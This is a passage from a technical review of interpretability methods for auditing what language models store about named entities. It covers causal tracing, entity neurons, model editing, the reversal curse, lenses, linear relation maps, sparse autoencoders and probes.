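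That result could also mean that early attention only collects information the feed-forward blocks need to look up the facts. Switching off early attention would then prevent the lookup no matter where the facts are stored. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* had already reported strong early attention effects in GPT-J. A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), attributed them to the model recognising a name that is split over several tokens. That cannot fully explain the pattern in Qwen, because Choe and colleagues also found it for single-token names.

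The cause of the difference remains unknown. Choe and colleagues compared the models' feed-forward width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these separated the two groups. Models within the same family also differed. Switching off early attention showed that Llama 3.2 3B depended on it, while a Qwen-based DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters gave inconsistent results.

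Where a fact ends up matters more to someone reading activations than which type of block contributes it. The last token of the name remained important in all the families, but for single-token names, the token immediately after the name became more important in every model tested, so an auditor should probably read that one as well.

### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for a single neuron, rather than a whole layer, that gives a model access to its stored facts about one entity. They call a neuron tied to one entity an entity cell. A neuron here is a unit of a feed-forward block that responds to one pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

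To find candidates, they gave models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's response at the last token of the name. They standardised each response against 399 unrelated prompts and scored the neuron by

stability = (mean response)² / standard deviation of the response.

A neuron with a mean response of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36. Another with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 scores 16, because its response varies more with the rest of the prompt. Yona and colleagues took the highest-scoring neuron as the candidate for each of 200 popular entities in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the clearest results, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

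They then tested whether the model relied on these neurons. Multiplying the response of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalised measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123. Recall about Donald Trump barely changed, at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, suppressing 131 of the neurons substantially reduced recall about the corresponding entity without making the model break down.

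In the reverse experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the vector at X to an average over many entities and activated one entity's cell. Of the 109 questions they used, all of which the model could answer when the name was present, 63.3% had the right answer among the five most probable next tokens. With the average vector alone, or with a different entity's cell, only 1.8% did. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, but that can't explain so large a gap.

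The results were much weaker outside the Qwen2.5 family. In the table, a cell passes the injection test if activating it restores at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and clearly outperforms the controls.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
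| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo's neurons did well on injection, but suppressing one also damaged recall about the control entity. The newer Qwen3-8B also had candidate neurons in its early layers, but their effects were less consistent. Other models may spread the same information over many neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss.

An entity cell shows which entity the model has recognised, but not what the model believes about it. An auditor who activates the cell and then asks questions is still relying on the model's answers. The cells might help match different names to the same entity, since Qwen2.5-7B used one cell for both "FBI" and the bureau's full name, one for Paris in several scripts, and one for most misspellings of Obama. But they do not always distinguish between entities. The list that Yona and colleagues published has one cell for both Madrid and the football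 club Atlético de Madrid, perhaps because the two names end in the same word, although Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. The study covered only popular entities, so it is not yet known whether a private individual with a handful of mentions in the training text would have a cell.

### Tracing relations to attention heads

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied how information about the relation between two entities reaches the prediction in newer models. They used four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with one to eight billion parameters, and had each model fill in sentences whose two entities were blanked out. They recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream just before the model wrote the second entity, and trained a probe to identify the relation from these contributions.

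Trained on five examples of each of five relations, the probe was right 91% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe trained on the full attention state, without separating the heads, reached 87%. When Popovič and Färber used only what the heads had drawn from the last token of the first entity, accuracy fell to 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore came from other words in the sentence, as the three-step account predicts.

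Some relations were far easier to identify than others. In a harder test with 16 relations, the average F1 score was between 67% and 72%, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score was 99% for "constellation", which links a star to its constellation, and 40% for "part of". The probe was less precise for relations that can take many objects and for relations whose entity pairs tend to be linked in several ways. Many associations an auditor would care about, such as a person's connection to a company, have both properties.

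The blanked sentence already specified which relation the model had to complete, so the probe recovers that relation. Its accuracy is no evidence that the heads would reveal which relations the model associates with a name when the text doesn't specify one.

### Does knowing where a fact is help to change it?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward block as a lookup table, in which a vector identifying the entity is the key and a vector carrying its attributes is the value. To insert a new fact, ROME computes the key *k* for the name and finds a value *v* that makes the model output the new attribute. It then changes *W* so that

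*W*_new *k* = *v*,

while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine, and it still described his fellow physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects.

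Hase and colleagues checked whether this match between tracing and editing held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many seemed to lie outside the layers that researchers usually edit, yet editing those layers still worked. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, edits were if anything slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across edits, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

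Results from ROME alone may say little about the value of tracing. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though more than 40% of the variation was still unexplained on average.

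Hase and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch between tracing and editing results. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. The mismatch may also arise because tracing finds the activations that carry a fact during a run, while editing looks for the weights whose alteration best changes the output. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as informative about activations. Earlier work had concentrated on where models store facts, and Geva and colleagues cite the mismatch as their reason for studying how models recall them.

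Under the second explanation, the part of tracing that an audit needs remains useful, because an auditor wants to read activations and does not need to rewrite weights. But the auditor can no longer use editing to check a location, since a successful edit at some layer is not evidence that the model stores the fact there.

### Patching shows where, not what

Patching cannot discover an attribute, because every indirect effect is a change in the probability of a particular answer, which the auditor must already have. The auditor could use the model's own most probable answer, but then questioning has already found the attribute, and patching only adds where it came from. This can improve an audit's precision, as with Madame de Montesson, but not its coverage.

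The choice of facts also limits the conclusions. Meng and colleagues, Geva and colleagues, and Choe and colleagues all traced facts that the models completed correctly, which an auditor can find by asking the model. A model could plausibly use the same process for an attribute it rarely or never states, but these experiments provide no direct evidence that it does.

Based on this work, the natural first place to read is the vector at the last token of the name, after the early layers have enriched it. Attention only runs backwards, so this vector cannot depend on anything after the name. It is identical in "Jane Doe's employer is" and "Jane Doe's blood type is". If an attribute is in that vector, the model computed it without being prompted for it, which is what an auditor hoping to list unexpected beliefs would want.

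The same property limits what the vector contains. The model may add an attribute only at later positions, after the relation has appeared, as the attention heads with their own links between names and answers suggest. According to Popovič and Färber, later research shows that several mechanisms at the name, the relation and the final position contribute to an answer, and that their contributions are added together. An auditor can put the relation before the name, as in "The defendant in the lawsuit was Jane Doe", so that the vector at "Doe" can reflect it. But then somebody has to think of lawsuits first, which reading activations was supposed to make unnecessary.

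### The reversal curse

A model may also store a fact in a way that lets it recall the fact from only one of the two entities involved. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the training sentences put the name first, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right description for 50% of the names but the right name for 0% of the descriptions. When they put the description first, its accuracy was 96.7% in the same direction and 0.1% in reverse. Paraphrases of the facts, larger models and different training settings did not improve recall in the reverse direction.

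When the questions were reversed, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. An auditor would therefore have missed the fact whether they read the generated text or scored candidate names by probability. The models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the problem lay in what they had learned from training.

The effect is milder for real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. Web text probably contains many more sentences that start with the famous child. Calderon and colleagues found a smaller gap for GPT-5, which suggests that more recent models do better, but they tested facts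 from Wikipedia, and a well-known fact is likely to appear somewhere in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even training on the entire internet would not remove the problem, because most things are mentioned rarely. The problem is therefore a particular concern in audits of what a model believes about private individuals.

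The reversal curse applies only where a fact has a meaningful inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reverse task using triples. If training presents A, relation R and B, the task is to predict A from B under the inverse relation. For example, the inverse of "mother of" is "child of". But a model that has learned that Jane Doe is a nurse need not answer "Jane Doe" when asked to name a nurse.

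Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove why the failure occurs in a simplified one-layer transformer. This model scores each possible answer by adding up the weights from the tokens in the prompt to that answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the weight from Alice to Bob. Answering "Who is Bob's wife?" requires a high weight from Bob to Alice, but training leaves that weight equal to the weights from Bob to every other wife in the data, so all the wives get the same score and the model has no basis for choosing Alice.

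Ma and colleagues then added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which weights training produces, and the simplified model then gives the right answer the highest score. Adding such sentences also raised a real one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%.

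A model that can answer in both directions may still store the fact as two separate entries. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words as well as to continue text. This raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities to 45% for Gemma 3 4B when training sometimes hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, but accuracy was zero when training never hid it. They then compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse and found the two far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe could not tell whether a change in activations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the model had probably learned two separate entries, though a non-linear link between them remains possible. The edits by Meng and colleagues also suggest separate entries, since changing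 a fact in both directions took two edits.

An auditor who reads the activations at "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may therefore find no trace of Tom Cruise, although the model links the two whenever his name comes first. In a crawl, the auditor can search for her name as an object, but to do the same with activations, the auditor would have to read those of every entity that might be connected to her. Similarly, if the training text always named the other party to the builder's lawsuit before him, the auditor may be able to read the lawsuit only from the activations for that party, whose name the auditor does not have.

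## Reading attributes from the entity's own representation

The closest thing to an unprompted list of a model's beliefs about an entity comes from reading the vector at the last token of the entity's name. By the middle layers, the model has already added many attributes to that vector, whatever question may follow. It is hard to turn those few thousand numbers into statements about a person or a company.

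### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the step that normally turns the last-layer vector into token scores and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer:

scores = *U* norm(x(*l*)),

where x(*l*) is the activation at layer *l*, norm is the rescaling that the model normally performs before its final step, and *U* is the unembedding matrix. The auditor then looks at the tokens with the highest scores.

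In Geva and colleagues' examples from layer 40 of GPT-2's 48 layers, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, layer 35 produced "NHL", "Rangers", "Canucks", "Oilers", "Islanders" and "Leafs". Messier played for the Rangers, the Canucks and the Oilers, but never for the other two teams. An auditor can't tell from this list whether GPT-2 links him to all five clubs or just to hockey in general, because the lens returns words without showing how they relate to him.

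To measure how relevant such words were, Geva and colleagues built a reference set for each entity. They retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mentioned it, split them into tokens, and removed duplicates, very short tokens and common words. The attributes rate is then

attributes rate = (number of the top *k* tokens that are in the reference set) / *k*.

With *k* = 50, the rate at the last token of the name rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the name's token vectors before the first layer scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers had added a lot of relevant information.

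An attributes rate of 50% means that about 25 of the top 50 tokens were in the reference set. For GPT-2 that set contained 1,154 tokens on average, so those 25 tokens cover only about 2% of it. The set can also differ from what the model believes, because it includes any fairly uncommon word that appears in a paragraph about the entity and omits anything Wikipedia doesn't mention. If a model wrongly associated a builder with fraud, the token "fraud" would lower his attributes rate, although it might be the most important finding of the audit.

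The rate is closer to a loose form of precision, since it measures the share of reported words that have some connection to the entity. It also provides little information about any particular attribute, since the attribute GPT-2 went on to state ranked only about 1,000th on average.

### Lenses that correct for the layer

The logit lens assumes that a direction in the vector has the same meaning at every layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace this assumption with a measurement. Their Jacobian lens relies on the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much a small change in each number of one vector changes each number of another. They ran 1,000 prompts through a model, computed the Jacobian from each layer's activations to the last-layer vectors at the same and later tokens, and averaged the results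 into one matrix *J*(*l*) per layer. The scores are then

scores = *U* norm(*J*(*l*) x(*l*)).

The top tokens are those that the activation would make the model more likely to output, now or later, across many different contexts. This lens gives meaningful readings at layers where the logit lens produces nonsense, although its readings in the first third of the layers are still mostly noise. Its basic version can find only single-token concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also report that it does not read most of the features a model represents, because it is designed to find what the model is ready to put into words. It could therefore miss an attribute that affects the model's behaviour but is not ready to be put into words.

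*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) adapted the idea to named entities. Its entity lens uses the prompt "{name} is known for". It averages the Jacobians for eight other entities of the same type, such as countries, and multiplies the entity's vector by the average. Another version first subtracts the vectors of the other entities, so that shared attributes cancel out. For Russia, this should favour "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe".

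The subtraction can also remove the attribute that the auditor wants. Rohweder and colleagues read the vectors of 61 French speakers. The token "French" had a median rank of 47 when the eight comparison entities spoke other languages, but fell to 665 when all eight spoke French. Without the subtraction, it ranked 55th even with the French-speaking comparison group.

### A lens compared with the model's own text

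Rohweder and colleagues also made a rare direct comparison between reading a name's vector and letting the model write about the entity. For 14 relations, they had the open model OLMo-3-7B write 90-token continuations of two general prompts about each entity, and checked whether a distinctive word from the correct object appeared. They then checked whether the entity lens placed the object among its top five tokens. The table shows seven of the relations.

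| Relation | Entities | Object in the model's text | Object in the lens's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 24 | 96% | 71% |
| Athlete to sport | 318 | 69% | 36% |
| Person to university | 91 | 32% | 0% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 29% | 42% |
| Person to occupation | 821 | 25% | 12% |
| Company to headquarters | 674 | 23% | 2% |
| Person to father | 942 | 11% | 1% |

The object appeared more often in the text than in the lens output for 12 of the 14 relations. The exceptions were a country's capital and its largest city. The comparison favours the text, which had 180 tokens in which to mention the object, while the lens had five. Some of the figures are also low because OLMo doesn't hold the facts. Even so, the result is discouraging for using a lens to find what a model leaves out. The lens tended to do well on the relations that the model mentioned unprompted (a correlation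 of 0.57), so the two methods mostly found the same kinds of attribute.

How closely a model's answers match its activations also depends on the form of the question. In *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered two kinds of question about 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model picked the two words most related to a cue from a set of 16, and over many sets it compared the cue with every other noun. In the free-association task, it listed five words that came to mind, 126 times for each cue. The correlation between how similar two cues' responses were and how similar their activations were was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association.

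In free association, as in a crawl, the model decides what to mention. Free association reflected the model's internal organisation much less well than choices among fixed candidates did. This supports adding scored candidates to a crawl, though the study covers common nouns and measures similarity between words rather than lists of attributes. Other models' activations predicted a model's internal similarities (correlation 0.74) far better than its own answers did. Much of what an auditor reads from a vector may therefore be common to many models rather than specific to the one under audit.

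### Linear relation decoding

A lens doesn't show which relation connects a word to an entity. Linear relation decoding avoids this problem by fixing the relation in advance. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied the computation that leads from a name's vector, *s*, to the last-layer vector, *o*, from which the model predicts the object. The real computation passes through many layers, but they asked whether a much simpler formula could stand in for it:

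*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

where the matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every entity and differ only between relations. They estimate the two as follows:

1. Choose a relation, such as "plays the instrument", and eight examples of it, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet.
2. Run the model on a sentence that expresses the relation for each example. Record the name's vector *sᵢ* at a chosen layer and the final vector *oᵢ*.
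3. Compute the Jacobian *Wᵢ* from *sᵢ* to *oᵢ*, and set *bᵢ* = *oᵢ* − *Wᵢsᵢ*.
4. Average the eight matrices to get *W* and the eight vectors to get *b*.

To read the attribute for a new entity, the auditor computes *Ws* + *b* from the entity's vector *s* and converts the result into token scores. Hernandez and colleagues multiply *Ws* by a constant greater than one because the averaged matrix underestimates how much the output changes between entities.

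Suppose, for example, that *s* and *o* are single numbers instead of vectors. If *o* is 10 when *s* is 3, and a small increase in *s* raises *o* by twice as much, then *W* is 2 and *b* is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. For a new entity with an *s* of 5, the formula predicts an *o* of 2 × 5 + 4 = 14. This prediction is good only if the slope stays close to 2 between 3 and 5.

Rohweder and colleagues tested what each term contributes, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals gave the right capital for 12 of them. When they kept its *b* but took *W* from the map for largest cities, the number was still 12. With *b* alone, it was zero. So *b* seems to specify the relation, while *Ws* supplies information about the entity.

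Hernandez and colleagues tried the method on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. The map succeeded if its top token matched the model's own prediction. For 48% of the relations, it succeeded for most entities. It worked worst when the objects were names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its predictions more than 6% of the time. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for a model to encode linearly at a single layer. This is a problem for auditors, because a person's spouse, employer and opponent in a lawsuit are all people or companies.

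Results for the newer OLMo-3-7B are similar. Rohweder and colleagues found that the maps matched the model for 95% of athletes' sports and 92% of people's native languages, but for only 7% of fathers and 5% of chief executives. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer and the scaling constant using the same entities they scored.

Some of the high scores also overstate what the maps recover. The map for universities matched the model 59% of the time, but the score depends only on the first token of each answer, and OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. Maps from a personal name to the birthplace or religion it suggests reached 97%. A linear map can reproduce a model's stereotypes about names at least as well as its knowledge of individuals, so the auditor needs control names here as much as when questioning the model.

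Rohweder and colleagues could predict which relations the maps would work for without using the relation itself. Across 28 relations, the maps did better where the entity lens ranked the model's answer highly, with a correlation of 0.74. They conclude that linear decoding works mainly when the name readily evokes the answer. The attributes rate did not predict success in this way. Its correlation with the maps' success was −0.40 in OLMo and negative or close to zero in six other models. Within a relation, the entity lens only weakly predicted the maps' success on individual facts, with a median correlation of 0.24.

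### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues call a map used this way an attribute lens and apply it to activations from any text. When GPT-J processed "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports produced "basketball" and the lens for universities produced "Princeton". Both are correct, since Bradley attended Princeton and played professional basketball before becoming a US senator.

The attribute lens can often recover the true answer even when a prompt leads the model to output something false. One kind of prompt states a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," and then starts the sentence a third time. Another states the falsehood once and tells the model to repeat it exactly. On 11,891 prompts of the first kind, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time, while the lens ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. On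 the second kind, the lens ranked it first in 63% of cases.

The activations can therefore contain a correct attribute while the model outputs a false one. However, GPT-J answered all of these questions correctly without the distracting text, so an auditor could have found all of these facts by leaving that text out. The experiment is better evidence that a lens can recover correct attributes despite a misleading prompt than that it can find beliefs that careful questioning would miss.

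An attribute lens scores the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't need a list of candidates. An auditor could prepare maps for a hundred relations and apply them all to each new name with little extra work. As with test sentences, someone still has to choose the relations, but an attribute lens also requires examples of each.

Maps can also produce false positives, because they return an answer for any vector, including a sport for someone who has never played one. Hernandez and colleagues tested only entities for which the model had already given the correct object, so their success rates don't measure how often maps produce false positives. The 22 countries give some idea of the risk. OLMo correctly answered the questions about capitals and largest cities for all of them, but the maps returned Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. These cities are strongly associated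 with the countries, but the model doesn't identify them as the capitals or largest cities. An auditor who reported the maps' answers would attribute mistakes to the model that it doesn't make.

The choice of layer also matters. For the sport a person plays, the map worked between layers 7 and 17 of GPT-J's 28, then failed abruptly. When the examples in the prompt were just a name followed by a sport, so the sport was the next word, the later layers worked too. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that late layers discard information about the entity to make room for predicting the next word. Someone who reads only the last few layers may therefore find what usually follows a name instead of what the model associates with it.

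### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to read a vector without choosing a relation first. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *d* is a direction and each *a* is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation. Training minimises

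loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features.

A higher λ produces shorter lists of active features and less accurate reconstructions. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used ready-made dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B to look for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Each feature's score was the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for features that indicate unknown entities. A feature active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones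 would score 0.85. To find features that generalise across the four types of entity, they ranked each feature by its lowest score on any type.

The features that best distinguished known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, a feature for known entities was active on "LeBron James" and the film title "12 Angry Men". A feature for unknown entities was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the invented title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the model refuse almost all of 100 test questions, while strengthening the known-entity feature led it to make up an answer about Wilson Brown.

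Such features could help an auditor interpret an empty list, like those GPT-5.4 returned for some people. An empty list may mean that the model didn't recognise the name or that it declined to answer. An auditor with access to a model's activations could check whether the name activates the feature for known entities. The result would only be suggestive, because Ferrando and colleagues chose the features by how well they matched correct and incorrect answers, which is different from testing them on a model that recognises a person but withholds everything about them. The feature also doesn't show which attributes the model holds.

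A dictionary is the only method in this section that could, in principle, list every attribute in a name's vector, including those nobody had thought to look for. This would require a perfect reconstruction and a clear meaning for every feature, so that the features active at the name accounted for everything in the vector.

Real dictionaries fall short of this, partly because of how training works. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that activating a feature for one builder's lawsuit would lower the first term of the loss, the squared error, by 0.3. It would also raise the second term by 0.5, so training favours leaving the feature out. Information about the lawsuit then remains in the reconstruction error, which the auditor doesn't read. A dictionary also has a fixed size, and most private individuals appear too rarely in text for a feature of their own to reduce the average error by much.

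More general features might still capture many attributes of an obscure person. For example, the name of a nurse in Stuttgart might activate one feature for nursing and another for the city. But a feature for fraud would not show whether the person committed it, suffered it or prosecuted it. The auditor also has to interpret the features correctly. Ferrando and colleagues found their features by comparing two groups of entities they had already sorted, so they were testing for a particular property rather than reading an open-ended list. Their study did not measure what share of a model's attributes a dictionary captures, and without that measurement an auditor shouldn't assume the active features are complete. Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the vector and would miss any attribute the model adds later in the sentence.

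### Estimating how much there is to find

A simpler use of the name's vector is to estimate how much the model knows about an entity without identifying any of it. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN for this purpose. It takes the vectors at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model, and rescales and averages them into one vector *z*. The score is

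KEEN = σ(θ · *z*),

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Gottesman and Geva collected about five questions on each of 3,472 entities and trained θ to predict the share that the model would answer correctly. For Pythia 12B, an open model, that share was 0.67 for George Washington.

On new entities, the probe's scores correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at 0.32 at most. A version of the probe trained on biographies the models had written predicted the share of correct claims, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. The probe therefore captures much more than fame, though a correlation of 0.64 leaves about 60% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. It tends to overestimate knowledge of the entities a model knows least about.

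In one of Gottesman and Geva's experiments, reading a model's activations revealed knowledge that questioning it missed. They fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time. Its accuracy on many other entities fell, but the KEEN scores for those entities barely changed. They selected 85 entities with a clear gap, for which average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average KEEN score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49. They then took the vectors for these entities' names from a middle layer of the fine-tuned model and inserted them just before its last layer, skipping the layers in between. Accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level on average. The fine-tuned model still had the information in its activations, but its later layers were preventing it from answering. An auditor who relied on questions would have concluded that the model had lost roughly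 half of its knowledge about these entities.

KEEN can't identify the facts behind a score. In Gottesman and Geva's example, it might predict that 55% of the model's statements about Napoleon will be true without showing that the model doesn't know which military academy he attended. KEEN is trained to predict how accurately the model answers, so an entity the model has many false beliefs about should score low, just like one it has never encountered. The score is most useful for deciding where to search harder. For example, a high score for someone about whom the crawl found almost nothing is a good reason to ask more questions.

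### Whose vector is it?

All of these methods assume that the vector represents the intended entity. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested how well a vector identifies its entity by having the model reconstruct the full name from it. They took the vector at the last token of a name in a news text and fed it into the same model in place of the first word of a new input. They trained a second vector to act as an instruction to write the name.

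The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, even though most names were two or more tokens long and the vector came from only the last token. When Morand and colleagues repeated the experiment with random three-token sequences, their best model reproduced 9% of them. The model therefore seems to treat a name as a unit rather than just retaining the preceding tokens. The same model reproduced 93% of names when it could also copy from the original text.

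The vector at a name's last token was often enough to recover the whole name if the name was common in training text, but often not if it was rare, which is a concern for audits of private individuals. How common the name was mattered more than how many tokens it had. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover, but it made a landmark's country harder to decode. The last token is therefore still the better place to read attributes.

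Rohweder and colleagues found that, for rare names, the entity lens can return tokens that seem to describe something else with a similar name. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was "whistlebl", which fits the Norwegian law firm Thommessen, known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the top tokens concerned computer-controlled machining, which shares the abbreviation CNC. The last few tokens of each name seem to have outweighed the rest.

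Text before the name, unlike text after it, can change the reading. In "the statistician Michael Jordan", the attention blocks can carry information from "statistician" to the last token of the name, so the reading there can differ from the one in "the basketball player Michael Jordan". Morand and colleagues show how strong this influence can be with the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". In the last layer of Microsoft's Phi-2, the vector at "Lights" yielded "Paris", and the vector at "landmark" yielded "Eiffel Tower". Since "landmark" alone could refer to thousands of places, the model must have used the preceding words to identify the Eiffel Tower.

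The model may represent a famous namesake even when the prompt describes the intended person. Rohweder and colleagues say earlier research found that the lookup that fills the name's vector depends largely on the name and much less on the text before it. The auditor can check for this problem by reading the vector with no description, with a description of the intended person, and with a description of the namesake. If the first two readings both resemble the third, the vector probably represents the wrong person.

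Averaging over many documents is a poor substitute for a description. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged each noun's activations over 50 sentences from the web, the match with the model's forced choices was 0.35, compared with 0.46 when the noun appeared in the task's own instructions. They suggest that averaging mixes different senses of a word. If several people share a name, averaging would likewise mix information about them.

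Even a trivial change to the prompt can affect the result. In Qwen3 8B, the entity lens predicted the success of linear maps poorly when the name came first in the prompt, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation rose to 0.66 with a line break before the name and to 0.73 with "Entity:" before it. The first position probably works poorly because this model produces abnormally large vectors there for any text. Gottesman and Geva avoid a similar problem by starting their prompt with "This document describes". An auditor should therefore never put the name first, and should distrust any attribute that appears with only one opening phrase.

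## Probes that score candidate attributes

Lenses and linear maps decode a name's vector into tokens, many of which are wrong or only loosely related to the entity. An auditor who already has some candidate attributes, perhaps from a web crawl or from the person concerned, can instead use a probe to score each one. The auditor gives the model a question about the person together with one proposed answer, and the probe converts the resulting activation into a score for that answer. The auditor repeats this for every candidate and ranks them by score.

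### Training a probe

Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the same function that KEEN uses. Training starts from activations with labels, *y* = 1 for a correct answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, and looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

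loss = −Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

A correct answer adds about 0.1 to the loss if the probe scores it 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probe scores it 0.1. Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

The choice of training examples matters more than the formula. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe in four steps:

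1. Find questions that the model answers correctly, such as who wrote a particular book.
2. Take the model's own answer as the correct example. Then sample more answers, with a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, and pick a wrong one.
3. Run the model on the question with each of the two answers and record the activations.
4. Train a probe on each layer and keep the one that does best on a separate set of questions.

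The probe is supposed to learn how the model represents an answer it treats as correct, but the labels come from a database, so Gekhman and colleagues used questions the model could answer. If a model cannot identify a book's author, its activations for the real author and for another writer may not differ in any useful way. The researchers took the wrong answers from the model's own samples because earlier studies often invented them, and a model tends to assign invented answers a low probability. A probe could then do well by measuring probability instead of correctness. Gekhman and colleagues did not check whether either problem would have affected their results.

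In these studies, a correct answer is one that matches the database, but an audit should also find the false attributes that a model holds. There is some reason to think that a probe would score those highly too. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that activations for one class of false answers largely overlap with those for true answers, while activations for another class form separate clusters that are easy to detect. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and much less whether the answer is true. This makes a model's mistakes harder to catch, but it helps an auditor who wants to find what the model believes, whether or not it is true.

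### Held-out facts and control tasks

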